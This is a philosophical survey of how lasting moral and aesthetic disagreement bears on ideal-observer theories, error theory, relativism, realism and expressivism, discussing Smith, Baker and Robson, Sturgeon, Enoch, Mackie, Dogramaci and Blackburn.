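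Firth's phrase "any ideal observer" requires all ideal observers to agree, so a single dissenter can prevent something from being valuable. A majority rule avoids this, but it makes value depend on how many observers favour each side. Fighting over insults would become valuable if enough people like Cara were born. If merely possible people count too, there may be infinitely many on each side and no majority.

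A majority can also rank things in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered about elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose Ann ranks a hospital first, a school second and a park third. Ben ranks the school first, the park second and the hospital third, and Cara ranks the park first, the hospital second and the school third. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. If "better" means what most idealised evaluators would prefer, each option is better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one.

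Requiring only one favourable evaluator is too permissive. If an act is right whenever at least one evaluator would approve of it, and wrong whenever at least one would disapprove, then letting the robber off is both right and wrong. In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) considers a similar rule for art, on which a claim is true if at least one ideal critic accepts it. If one critic accepted a claim and another accepted its negation, both would be true. Baker objects that each critic would then seem to be at fault for not believing both.

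Smith prefers a version in which the response of the speaker's own idealised self counts. If everyone's idealised selves would converge, this version gives the same results as one that requires them all to agree. But if Ann's and Cara's would want different things, the truth of "it is desirable to let the robber off" depends on which of them is speaking. A theorist who chose this version because it was simple, and expected convergence, could unintentionally end up a relativist.

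### Concluding that nothing is valuable

Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* that reasons require convergence, which commits him to the conclusion that if people would not converge, nobody has any reason to do anything. This would be an error theory, the view that evaluative claims are meant to state facts but all fail because there are no such facts. For example, people who call someone a witch claim that she has magical powers, and all such claims are false because nobody has them. If people who call an act right are claiming that all reasonable people would agree about it, and there would be no such agreement, their claims are false in the same way.

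In *Moral Error Theory*, Lillehammer (2004) explores this kind of error theory and thinks that at least some moral thought involves a claim about agreement. People keep arguing and giving reasons, refuse to accept that agreement is out of reach, and are disappointed when they run out of arguments. Lillehammer also thinks that stubborn disputes, such as those over the status of animals or rival claims to territory, are good evidence that reasonable people would not agree.

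As Sobel objected, Smith's conclusion would deprive people even of their reason to avoid pain. It is very hard to believe that whether Ann has a reason to take her hand off a hot stove depends on what Caligula would want.

A committed error theorist could reply that Ann merely *wants* to take her hand away, and that there are no reasons beyond such wants. But most people are much more confident that Ann has a reason to avoid pain than that reasons require universal agreement, so they will sensibly give up the requirement. Sobel's objection is weaker against an error theory about morality alone, because Ann's reason to avoid her own pain might depend only on Ann, even if nothing were morally right or wrong. Smith now says it is unsurprising that some readers took his book to support this narrower error theory.

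Lillehammer considers whether an error theorist should give up moral thought, continue with it as a useful fiction, or revise it so that it no longer involves the claim about agreement. The fiction would work well enough when little was at stake. People might cook dinner or wash up for the sake of a make-believe agreement, but they are unlikely to give up their lives' work for one. For the fiction to work when more was at stake, some people would have to believe it, and anyone who knew the truth would have to let them make sacrifices because of a falsehood.

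Lillehammer thinks that revision is more promising for people who take morality seriously. They would make moral judgements relative to a framework of assumptions, without claiming that every reasonable person would accept that framework. Smith had similarly suggested, in his 1989 symposium with Lewis and Johnston, that if all judgements of rightness turned out to be strictly false, people might conclude that rightness "isn't everything we thought it was" and adopt a relativistic dispositional theory. Someone could therefore accept an error theory as a description of what people have meant by "right" and indexing as a proposal for what they should mean from now on.

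### Keeping only what everyone would favour

Disagreement about robbers and insults need not affect something that everyone would favour. Sobel suggests Smith could say that Ann has a reason to do something if and only if all rational people would want to do it in her circumstances. She would then keep her reason to avoid pain as long as everyone agreed about pain, even if they disagreed about punishment.

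Sobel rejects this version too, though he finds it less absurd. He likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and he thinks this alone gives him a reason to choose it. Anyone who denies this has to say either that chocolate doesn't benefit him more than vanilla, or that he has no reason to prefer what benefits him. Smith could treat the preference as part of the circumstances, as he did with beer and wine, but Sobel's reason would still depend on whether strangers agree, even though his liking for chocolate seems to be enough.

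If evaluative truths require every possible rational being to agree, there may be very few of them. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Unless the ideal conditions excluded him, his indifference alone would mean that no one else had a reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays.

Unlike a majority, a unanimous group can't rank things in a circle. If everyone prefers the hospital to the school and the school to the park, everyone prefers the hospital to the park. But requiring unanimity will leave many comparisons without an answer. Ann, Ben and Cara don't all agree about any two of the three options, so none is better than any other.

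The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar restriction in his 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition". He proposed that a very powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that those wishes agreed. He was addressing the practical question of what such a system should do when people's wishes conflict.

The theory also has trouble classifying acts on which idealised evaluators disagree. Calling these acts permissible because not everyone would condemn them takes a side in the dispute. Cara thinks it would be wrong to let the robber off, so a theorist who calls it permissible agrees with Ann and Ben against her. To remain neutral, the theorist would have to deny that letting him off is right, wrong or permissible.

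Baker notices a related oddity in the case of art. Suppose a claim is true if ideal critics all accept it and false otherwise. If they are divided over whether Mozart is a better composer than Beethoven, then "Mozart is the better composer" and "Mozart is not the better composer" are both false, although ordinarily the negation of a false claim is true.

### Neither true nor false

Baker avoids this result by treating contested claims as neither true nor false. Baker and Robson, in *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics*, call the resulting theory Humean absolutism, because it takes two ideas from Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste". One is that the joint verdict of ideal critics, who are perceptive, practised and free of prejudice, sets the standard for art. The other is that even these critics will sometimes differ, because people have different temperaments and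 live in different ages and countries. Baker and Robson do not claim that Hume himself held their theory, which has three parts:

- A claim about the value of art is true if and only if ideal critics converge in accepting it.
- It is false if and only if they converge in accepting its negation.
- If some ideal critics accept it and others accept its negation, it is neither true nor false.

Critics who have no opinion don't prevent convergence. The theory also allows a claim to be true when neither of its parts is true. Every critic would presumably accept that Mozart either is or is not the better composer, so that claim is true even if critics disagree about whether he is.

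Baker and Robson respond to philosophers such as Max Kölbel, who argue that only relativism can explain *faultless disagreement*, in which two people contradict each other and neither is at fault. Suppose Mary thinks Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is better than Mozart's Twenty-Fifth, and Jane denies it. Both know the music well and have listened carefully. Contextualists, who think that each woman is talking about her own standard of taste, can say that both are right but have trouble explaining why they disagree. Absolutists can explain the disagreement but seem forced to say that one of them is wrong. Truth relativists say that Jane denies exactly what Mary asserts, and that each is right by her own standard.

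According to Humean absolutism, if ideal critics are divided over the two symphonies, neither Mary nor Jane has said anything true. Since it is normally a mistake to believe something that isn't true, both seem to be at fault. Baker and Robson propose instead that in art it is a mistake to believe a claim which no ideal critic would accept. They suggest that part of the point of judging art is to become more like an ideal critic, and an ideal critic could side with either Mary or Jane. This rule alone would let Mary believe both that Beethoven's symphony is better and that it isn't, so they also suggest requiring that some ideal critic would hold all of her beliefs together.

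Their theory is absolutist because a claim has the same truth value for everybody, even when that value is "neither true nor false". It also limits how much disagreement is faultless. Baker imagines someone who thinks that "Three Blind Mice" is better music than Beethoven's Fifth. If ideal critics all prefer the symphony, this person is wrong. A relativist who says that a claim is true for anyone whose taste supports it has to say that the nursery rhyme is better for people who prefer it.

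A relativist could reply that only refined taste counts. Baker objects that a weak requirement, such as spending more time listening, may not remove a preference for the nursery rhyme "Three Blind Mice". A requirement strong enough to remove it would bring back the objective standard that relativists wanted to avoid. That standard is less awkward for an ideal-response theorist, who already thinks one set of ideal conditions applies to everybody. But if someone would still prefer the nursery rhyme under those conditions, a theorist who indexes value to individuals has to accept that it is better for that person.

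The main objection to Humean absolutism is that believing something seems to involve taking it to be true. If Mary learns that ideal critics are divided, she learns that her claim isn't true, so it seems she should stop believing it. Baker and Robson answer by appealing to J. R. G. Williams's view that each subject has its own rule about what to believe when a claim is indeterminate. As evidence, Williams points out that philosophers who broadly agree about how to respond to the chance of an event have very different views about how to respond to indeterminacy.

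Even so, Mary has little reason to argue with Jane if she knows that an ideal critic could hold Jane's opinion. Baker and Robson say they may have to concede this, but reply that relativists have the same difficulty. They set out only to show that someone can believe in faultless disagreement without becoming a relativist, and they seem to have succeeded.

Humean absolutism is harder to accept for morality. Mary and Jane can each go on playing the record they prefer, but a judge has to decide whether to send the robber to prison. If it is neither true nor false that the robber should go, the judge may believe that he should or that he shouldn't, and the theory gives no help in choosing. The rule about belief is also dangerously permissive. If Caligula is one of the ideal evaluators, it is not a mistake to believe that torturing people for fun is good. A moral version of the theory would therefore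 need a way to exclude him without presupposing that he is wrong.

### Why lasting disagreement might support relativism

If value is indexed to individuals, it can be true for Ann and Ben that letting the robber off is right, and false for Cara. Ann also keeps her reason to avoid pain, whatever Caligula wants. Brandt favoured a relativist theory of ideal observers in a published discussion with Firth in 1955. Indexing is attractive if evaluators disagree, but that doesn't make their disagreement evidence for it.

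Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, finds relativism a puzzling response to disagreements that nobody can settle. Suppose Ann thinks that letting the robber off is right, Cara denies it, and nothing could show that one of them is correct and the other mistaken. If they really contradict each other, they can't both be correct, so it would be natural to conclude that neither is, which Sturgeon calls nihilism. He notes that a theorist whose ideal observers disagree could say that there is no moral truth about the contested issues, a possibility relativists have hardly discussed.

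Relativists say that Ann and Cara are both right. To avoid contradicting themselves, many of them interpret Ann as talking about what is right by her standards and Cara as talking about what is right by hers. But then Ann and Cara no longer disagree, and the argument began with their disagreement. Sturgeon accuses Harman of using both this interpretation and the ordinary one, on which Ann and Cara do disagree but a relativist should say that neither is right. Egan's *de se* theory is one attempt to let both of them be right without making them talk past each other.

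Sturgeon also describes a vegetarian who learns that an edible organism is on the borderline between plants and animals, and that there are two equally good ways to draw the line. She now has a problem, because she has to decide what her commitment to eating only plants amounts to. If "plant" had simply meant "plant by my standards", her commitment would already have been definite, and it wouldn't matter that other people could draw the line differently. People are also often troubled to learn that others have equally good moral standards, which suggests that by "right" they did not simply mean "right by my standards".

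Sturgeon thinks that if someone discovers that only her own standards have been guiding her moral judgements, she will probably lose confidence in those judgements rather than conclude that her standards make them true. He allows that taste may be different, as it seems to be with the coriander in the fish soup.

Ryan (2003), in *Moral Relativism and the Argument from Disagreement*, defends the traditional argument from disagreement to relativism against Sturgeon. As Ryan formulates it, different societies have moral disagreements that no reasoning could settle, so no single set of moral judgements is true for every society, and relativism is correct. But it could be that no set is true for every society because none is true for any society, and relativists need another premise to rule this out.

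Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, lists the thoughts that make relativism appealing. One is that people are not systematically wrong about the subject, and another is that each of them is by and large right despite thinking very different things. For an ideal-response theorist, the full argument might go like this:

1. Idealised evaluators would disagree about whether an act is right.
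2. No evaluator's response counts for more than another's, and no defensible change to the ideal conditions would make them agree.
3. Some people would speak truly if they called the act right, and others would speak truly if they denied it.
4. The act cannot be both right and not right in the same respect.
5. Therefore whether it is right depends on the person or group.

The second premise prevents the theorist from excluding Cara by, for example, requiring evaluators to be benevolent. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis also points out that relativists have to claim that no framework is better than all the others. But error theorists and Humean absolutists can both accept the first two premises, so relativists need the third to rule out those positions.

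The third premise is plausible when applied to some reasons and tastes. It is hard to deny that Ann has a reason to choose chocolate and Ben a reason to choose vanilla, but it is much less obvious that Ann and Cara are both right about the robber. Relativists sometimes appeal to a principle of charity, on which we should prefer interpretations that make most of what people say true. But interpreters apply this principle only within limits. Villagers who burned people as witches sincerely believed that witches existed, yet nobody concludes that this was true for them.

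An ideal-response theorist can explain why value might differ from witchcraft. On this theory, responses make things valuable, whereas nobody's responses could make a woman a witch. There are facts about what Ann and Cara would each favour under ideal conditions, but the error theorist and the Humean absolutist accept those facts too. They deny only that what Ann would favour is enough to make it true that letting the robber off is right. More evidence of disagreement won't settle whether it is enough, because that depends on what people mean by "right", or on what it would be best for them to mean by it.

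Davis rejects both relativism and error theory. On his view, which he calls divergentism, people might disagree even with all the relevant information and no errors in reasoning, but at least one of them would still be wrong, in a special sense of "wrong". A realist can easily say this. Davis thinks someone who makes moral truth depend on people's responses can say it too, because the norms for making moral claims, including a norm of consistency, help to determine which claims are true. But if Ann and Cara satisfy all these norms equally well, it is hard to see what could make Cara the one who is wrong.

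Davis adds that indexing may not deal with all disagreement. People who share their basic principles could disagree, even under ideal conditions, about what those principles imply. A relativist could also index truth to standards for interpreting the principles, but people could disagree about how to apply those standards too. Ann and Ben both favour letting off a man who committed one robbery thirty years ago. If they would disagree about a man who committed two, a relativist who had put them in the same group would have to either separate them or say that, within their group, it is neither true nor false that the second man should go free.

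## Realist and expressivist answers to lasting disagreement

If Ann and Cara would still disagree about the robber under ideal conditions, an ideal-response theorist has a problem, but a moral realist can say that either Ann or Cara is mistaken. If neither has overlooked any fact or argument, however, it is hard to see how anyone could know which one.

Expressivists think moral claims primarily express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts. They can say that Ann and Cara want different things done with the robber, and that neither is missing a fact. But they have to explain what Ann is worrying about when she wonders whether she is wrong.

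### Mackie's argument and the premise it lacks

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the error theorist J. L. Mackie gave the best-known modern argument from disagreement against realism, which he called the argument from relativity. It starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, periods and social classes. Mackie knew that these differences prove little by themselves, since scientists also disagree and few people conclude that there are no scientific facts. But he thought that scientists disagree because they have to speculate from too little evidence, whereas people's moral views come from how they live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation easier to believe than that people everywhere perceive objective values and most of them do so very badly.

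Even if Mackie is right about monogamy, it doesn't follow that there are no moral facts. A child may believe that smoking is harmful only because her parents do, and smoking is still harmful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie's explanation is equally compatible with there being moral facts and with there being none. At most, it shows that we don't need moral facts to explain why people disagree.

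This could still help an opponent of realism as part of a larger argument. Some philosophers, including Smith in 1994, treated growing agreement about questions such as slavery as evidence of moral truth. If changes in how people live explain both the agreement and the disagreement, the agreement is no longer evidence of moral truth. Harman argued more generally that we have no reason to believe in moral facts because we don't need them to explain anything we observe. But disagreement is then only a small part of the case against realism.

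For disagreement to count directly against moral facts, Mackie needs a further premise, that people could find out the moral facts if there were any. David Wiggins stated a principle of this kind in 1987: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." The argument would then go like this:

1. If a moral claim is true, people would come to agree on it in favourable circumstances.
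2. On many moral questions, people would not agree even in favourable circumstances.
3. Therefore, on those questions, neither side's claim is true.

Realists can also accept Wiggins's principle, which may look like an ideal-response theory, by saying that people would agree on a claim because it is true.

The argument depends on which circumstances count as favourable. If they include whatever it takes to see the moral truth, the first step is trivial, but nobody could establish the second without already knowing the moral truth. If they include only factual knowledge, sound reasoning and calm, the second step is much more plausible. But a realist can then reject the first, because Caligula might have all of these and still fail to see that torture is wrong.

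### How realists explain disagreement

A realist could say that there are moral truths we cannot know, just as the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either even or odd, though nobody will ever know which. This is consistent, but it keeps moral facts by giving up moral knowledge. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls the result "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

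Most realists therefore say that people can know at least some moral truths, which still lets them treat other moral truths as inaccessible. Philosophers' most persistent disputes tend to be about very general questions, such as what makes acts right. A realist could admit that nobody knows whether Kantians or utilitarians are correct and still claim to know that it is wrong to torture people for fun. This fits the surveys in which ethicists agreed much more about abortion and slavery than about moral theories.

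A realist could also follow Parfit in saying that some moral questions have no answer. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether the robber should go to prison, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. But two careful people looking at the man would probably notice that he was a borderline case and stop arguing, whereas competent people who disagree about morality often remain confident that there is an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for the view.

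Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, thinks that indeterminacy makes the disagreement even harder to explain. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who think it is definitely permissible and people who think it is definitely wrong are both mistaken, so the realist has to explain two mistakes instead of one. And if every important dispute were indeterminate, very few moral truths would be left for a realist to defend.

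Enoch suspects that disagreement seems so threatening partly because people conflate several arguments. He distinguishes ten and rejects some quickly. The ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we think it wrong, which shows only that somebody was mistaken. Telling people from another culture that their deepest convictions are false may be arrogant, but that is a reason to be polite and doesn't affect whether the convictions are true.

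Another argument, which Enoch associates with Harman, assumes that a person ought to do something only if he would be motivated to do it under suitable conditions. Since people's motivations differ widely, it would follow that no moral requirement applies to everyone. Enoch objects that this argument depends on the assumption about motivation rather than on disagreement. A realist who thinks that Harman's criminal ought not to steal, whatever he cares about, will reject that assumption regardless of how much people disagree.

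Enoch answers Mackie by offering several other explanations of moral disagreement. People reason badly, fail to imagine what others feel, and let others manipulate them. Above all, their interests distort their judgement. Peter Singer and Peter Unger, for example, argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, it is easy to see why hardly anyone agrees with them, since anyone who did would have to either give away most of their money or think less of themselves.

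Self-interest also helps to explain why people disagree less about subatomic particles than about morality, since the answers to questions about particles rarely affect people's finances. It also fits the pattern of moral disagreements. As Enoch points out, it would have been very surprising if the American South had condemned slavery and the North had defended it.

This explains disputes over slavery and charity well. It explains less well why the southern employers sympathised with a job applicant who had killed a man over an insult, because they had nothing obvious to gain. Enoch could appeal to one of his other explanations there, but he would need evidence that it applied.

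The hardest disagreements to explain are those in which neither side seems to have made a mistake. Enoch compares them with a dispute about arithmetic. Joan and John, who are intelligent and sober, work carefully through the same long calculation but get different answers. Even if we can't find a mistake, we should conclude that one of them made one, because we already believe that a sum has only one correct answer. Now suppose Dana thinks the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan thinks it shouldn't. A realist can likewise treat their disagreement as evidence that one of them has gone wrong, even if nobody can say how.

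Enoch's comparison shows that a realist can consistently deny that any moral disagreement is faultless. But people trust arithmetic partly because of experience. When Joan and John check each other's work, they will usually find the mistake, whereas Dan and Dana could check each other's arguments for years without finding one. If people who disagreed about long sums hardly ever found a mistake, we might begin to wonder whether sums had unique answers. Enoch concedes that an apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism for someone with no prior opinion about it, and he accepts that realists should explain why neither side appears to be at fault.

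In his view, the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism is to explain why people's moral beliefs would match moral truths that exist independently of them. This would be a problem even if everyone agreed, since they could all be wrong. Disagreement makes it harder because it rules out some possible answers. For instance, a realist can hardly say that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them when so many people seem to understand them and reject them.

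### Blunders and coherent rivals

Chappell, who asked why Parfit should worry more about actual opponents than imaginary ones, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. One kind is a sign that someone has blundered. If two thermometers in the same room show different temperatures, at least one must be faulty, and anyone relying on either has a reason to check it. Similarly, if a friend who reasons much as Ann does reaches a different conclusion about euthanasia, Ann has some evidence that she has made a mistake by her own standards. Merely imagining such a friend would give her no evidence of a mistake.

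Sarah McGrath uses disagreements between people who seem equally reliable to argue that many moral beliefs are not knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that the other person is mistaken than to think that she herself is. McGrath applies this to contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. Her argument doesn't threaten beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as that pain is bad. It may not even threaten opinions about capital punishment if Boespflug is right that ethicists mostly agree about it. The argument is compatible with realism, because she concludes only that people don't currently know some of the moral truths.

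The other kind of disagreement is between coherent outlooks. Suppose that Ann meets someone who thinks that the badness of pain varies with the phase of the moon. Each has worked out everything that follows from their own assumptions, and both know that they made no mistake in doing so. Ann therefore can't learn from the stranger's opinion that she has made a mistake. She learns only that there is an outlook she can't argue against without assuming something he rejects, and she could have learned this by imagining him. Chappell doesn't think it should bother her much, since anyone who defends an entire outlook has to rely on some part of it.

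This is a reasonable answer to the worry that Ann can't refute the stranger. But if she kept meeting people like him, she would learn how easily humans develop different starting points. She might then ask why hers should be the correct ones, which is Enoch's question about how moral beliefs could match independent truths.

Chappell had earlier defended a view on which coherent rivals matter more. According to *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), whether something is wrong for a person depends on whether their idealised self would disapprove of it. If all rational people's idealised selves would agree, everyone would be subject to the same morality. If they would not, there would be no basis for universal moral truths, and at most there would be truths relative to each agent. So if Ann and the stranger are both ideally rational, his disagreement prevents her views about pain from being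 universally true. Chappell was sympathetic, though, to Smith's prediction that rational people would agree.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The 2006 post adds that universal truth probably requires convergence in metaphysics too, and in every other subject people study by reflection alone. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the argument about morality, as one of Leiter's critics did. Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that lasting disputes about free will or the existence of numbers mean there are no right answers.

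An opponent of moral realism could accept the comparison with mathematics. Some able philosophers deny that there are mathematical objects, so it would not be absurd to reject realism about both mathematics and morality.

The comparison with epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is harder to accept. Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. If their disagreement meant that no beliefs are justified, nobody would be justified in believing the premises of the argument from disagreement. The premises might still be true, but nobody could use them to persuade anyone.

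The comparison with metaethics is even more awkward. Enoch points out that philosophers disagree about moral realism, and about arguments from disagreement, without either side seeming to have made a mistake. If such disagreement leaves nothing to be right about, then there is nothing to be right about in this dispute either. Similarly, if idealised philosophers would disagree about the principle that universal truth requires convergence, then the principle is not universally true by its own standard.

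However, arguments from disagreement always need further premises, and an opponent of realism can look for premises that apply only to morality. Mackie did this when he said that people's moral views come from their ways of life. An ideal-response theorist can say that people's responses determine which acts are right but not which numbers are prime, and can therefore treat value as relative without treating mathematics or metaethics the same way. But only someone who already has other reasons to accept an ideal-response theory can give this reply.

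People who seem to disagree may mean different things. William Alston suggested this about epistemologists who argue over whether a belief is "justified". That explanation is much less plausible for people who argue over whether abortion is wrong.

### What moral words refer to

In 1952, Hare imagined groups who all use "good" to commend things but apply it to very different people and acts. Suppose one group calls ruthless warriors good and another calls gentle peacemakers good. If the correct interpretation of a word makes most of what its users say true, "good" refers to a different property in each group's language. Then, when the groups argue about whether a ruthless warrior is good, both can be right, and neither is denying what the other says. Yet they seem to disagree. Hare concluded that moral disagreements are clashes between something like commands rather than conflicts of belief.

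The realist Richard Boyd avoided this conclusion by allowing for more error. He thought "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word over time. People used "gold" to refer to gold long before they knew its chemical composition, and they sometimes applied the word to other shiny metals by mistake. In the same way, two groups could both be talking about goodness even if one was often wrong about which things were good.

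Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. The planet's inhabitants use "right" much as we do, to guide their choices and to criticise one another. But in the thought experiment, the word's use is regulated on Earth by whether an act produces the most happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether the act obeys certain rules. Someone from Earth says it is right to push a man off a footbridge to save five people, and someone from Moral Twin Earth denies it. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, so both claims could be true. But most people would think that they disagree about whether to push the man.

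Some realists say that a word's role in guiding action is enough to determine what it refers to. Others say that words tend to refer to the most natural property available, meaning one that marks a real division in the world, such as being gold rather than being either gold or cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of explanation will seem ad hoc if it works only for moral words. A realist could also accept that both speakers are right about the facts and say that they disagree about how to use the word "right", or that they have conflicting attitudes towards pushing the man, though expressivists already explain the disagreement in that second way.

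*Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) argues that Harman and Street rely on an unstated theory of interpretation. Street points out that humans could have evolved to make very different evaluative judgements, such as that killing infants is admirable or that plants matter more than people. If all these possible populations disagreed about the same objective truths, most of them would be wrong, and we would have no good reason to think we were the exception. Believing that we were would be like expecting to win a lottery. To avoid this conclusion, Street makes people's reasons depend on their own evaluative attitudes.

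Harman compares morality with physics, where Einstein showed that whether two events are simultaneous depends on a frame of reference. Harman thinks it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that everyone who had ever called two events simultaneous was wrong. He thinks it is better to interpret them as saying something true relative to their own frame. He interprets moral judgements in the same way, as true relative to moral frameworks. On his view, having a reason is a relation between a consideration, a person, an act and a framework, although people may have thought it involved only the first three.

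Dogramaci is willing to assume that the correct interpretation makes most of people's moral beliefs true, but denies that this leads to relativism. If an Aztec calls it permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice and an ancient Egyptian denies it, then according to Dogramaci they may have different concepts of permissibility, just as the Aztecs had a concept of avocados and the Egyptians had one of olives. Neither concept of permissibility refers to a moral framework. So when we say that Caligula has no reason to torture people, we are using our own concept, and what we say is true whatever Caligula wants. Street, by contrast, has to say that an ideally coherent Caligula may have no reason to stop torturing people.

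This avoids relativism about Caligula, but it means the Aztec and the Egyptian do not disagree about what is true. Dogramaci recognises that people can disagree in other ways, for instance about what to do.

Dogramaci assigns concepts to whole communities so that an individual, such as a racist member of Congress, can be wrong by the standards of the shared concept. But if a community's moral words are true of whatever its members typically apply them to, then the lone opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society also seems to be mistaken. Dogramaci allows for other constraints on interpretation, and the view would need one that lets such reformers be right.

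Timothy Williamson defends a similarly undemanding realism in *Good as Usual* (2025). According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson thinks that evaluative claims often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of these truths. Street objected to Boyd's realism that if two communities used "good" for different properties, nothing independent of their attitudes would make one community's sense of the word better. Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths, and that one of the properties might be more natural than the other.

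Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson about this, but argues that knowing such truths does not settle what to do. Suppose that, in our sense of "ought", we ought to kill one person to save five. Clarke-Doane writes the sense used on Moral Twin Earth as "ought-twin", and in that sense we ought-twin not to kill the one. A visitor could know everything about both properties and still have to decide whether to kill the one. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do does not help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

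It also does not help if one property is more natural. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different properties. One community's property is more natural because all the food that community likes contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude from this that the community has better taste in food.

A realist could insist that someone who knows what she ought to do has nothing left to decide. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma about what it means for knowledge to "settle" a decision. If it means that some further fact holds, there will be a corresponding twin fact, and the visitor will still have to choose. If it means that she has committed herself to acting, then her commitment, not her knowledge, has settled the matter. The argument applies to any theory on which questions about what we ought to do are questions of fact,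 so an ideal-response theorist has the same problem. It does not affect expressivists who think that deciding what one ought to do just is deciding what to do.

### Blackburn's tree

On an expressivist view, Ann and Cara disagree because they can't both get their way about the robber. Their disagreement is real even if no fact would show which of them is right, and whether or not they would ever agree. But *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a review of a later book by the expressivist Simon Blackburn, raises the worry that expressivism leads back to relativism. If an ethical outlook reflects people's attitudes, people with different attitudes will have different outlooks, and each may seem to have an equal claim to be true.

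Blackburn, who calls his position quasi-realism, holds that moral claims express attitudes and tries to explain why people are still entitled to talk like realists, for instance by calling moral claims true and admitting that they might be mistaken. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he proposed that a moral claim is true, roughly, if it belongs to the best possible set of attitudes, which someone would reach by taking every opportunity to improve her outlook. For Blackburn, calling a change an improvement also expresses an attitude, so he isn't trying to define value in terms of facts about how people would respond, though his proposal resembles the ideal-response theories that do.

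An outlook may be able to improve in more than one way, which Blackburn pictures as different branches of a tree. He uses an example from Hume, who remarked that a reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Suppose one branch leads to an admirable sensibility that ranks Ovid higher, and another to an equally admirable one that ranks Tacitus higher. "Ovid is the better writer" might then seem true on one branch and false on the other.

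Blackburn replies that someone who realises that the two branches are equally good has a reason to revise her view. If she admires the other sensibility as much as her own, she should stop thinking that Ovid is better and conclude that neither writer is. So the branch that ranked Ovid higher was not the best possible outlook, because she could improve it by appreciating the other one. Baker and Robson would let her go on believing that Ovid is better as long as some ideal critic agreed with her.

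This works well for Ovid and Tacitus. It could also work for the robber, if Ann came to admire Cara's sternness as much as her own forgiveness. She might then decide that a judge could reasonably either imprison him or let him off. But Cara may think that Ann's forgiveness is a moral failing and that nobody could improve by becoming more like her. For Cara there is then only one good branch, so she has nothing to revise. The people who worry us most, such as Caligula, seem to be like this, since we don't admire his sensibility and he presumably doesn't admire ours.

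Blackburn thinks relativism adds nothing in these cases. In an extract from *Truth: A Guide*, he considers a dispute with someone called Genghis, who approves of foxhunting. A relativist might point out that hidden psychological forces have led each of them to his opinion. But the two of them would then have to ask which of these forces to be proud of, and that is more or less the question of whether to ban foxhunting. Blackburn gives the same reply to the claim that two ethical outlooks are equally good. He thinks this is a moral judgement, which requires a moral argument, and the fact that people have different attitudes doesn't establish it.

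### Whether an expressivist can doubt herself

Blackburn also has to explain what Ann means when she says that she might be wrong about euthanasia. Ridge describes the usual quasi-realist answer in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*. On this answer, Ann is worried that some improvement in her outlook, perhaps more knowledge or a better imagination, would lead her to change her mind.

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan grants that this explains many ordinary doubts. But he argues that it can't explain the thought that one might be fundamentally wrong, meaning that one might have a mistaken moral view that would survive every change one would regard as an improvement.

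Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, illustrates a problem for quasi-realism with two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. Ann thinks it is wrong and Ben doesn't, and neither would change their mind however much they improved by their own standards. Ann can easily think that Ben is fundamentally wrong, because this only expresses her attitude to what he does with eggs. But she can't make sense of the thought that *she* is fundamentally wrong. On Blackburn's account, she would have to worry that an improvement would change her mind while also supposing that no improvement would. So quasi-realism seems to imply that Ann is immune to a kind of error that other people can make. Blackburn himself had said that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think this.

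Ann can never be certain that her view would survive every improvement, so she still has reason to be cautious. But she does have a guarantee that her view is correct if it would survive, and she has no such guarantee about Ben's.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused real improvements with changes that Ann would recognise as improvements. Her outlook could be so bad that she would fail to recognise a real improvement, and then she could be wrong even though nothing would persuade her. Lenman doubts that this reply is enough. If everyone Ann admires, or could come to admire, agrees with her about eggs, it is still unclear what an expressivist could mean by saying that Ben might be right.

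Lenman's own answer is that smugness is a vice in people who have to discuss their disagreements, and so is its opposite, having so little confidence in one's convictions that one gives way to anybody. Ann avoids both vices if she is reasonably confident and as willing to change her mind as she expects Ben to be, a rule that treats the two of them alike. Lenman adds that people who bother to argue usually assume their disagreement isn't fundamental. He thinks they are usually right, because human beings agree about so much else, and he warns against diagnosing fundamental disagreement too quickly when people are so far from being fully informed and rational.

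But Egan's objection is about what Ann can think. She could be very modest when she talks to Ben and still be unable to make sense of being fundamentally wrong herself. Lenman accepts that she can't make sense of it. He says that moral truth, as expressivists understand it, isn't objective enough for people to be cut off from it in the way Egan imagines.

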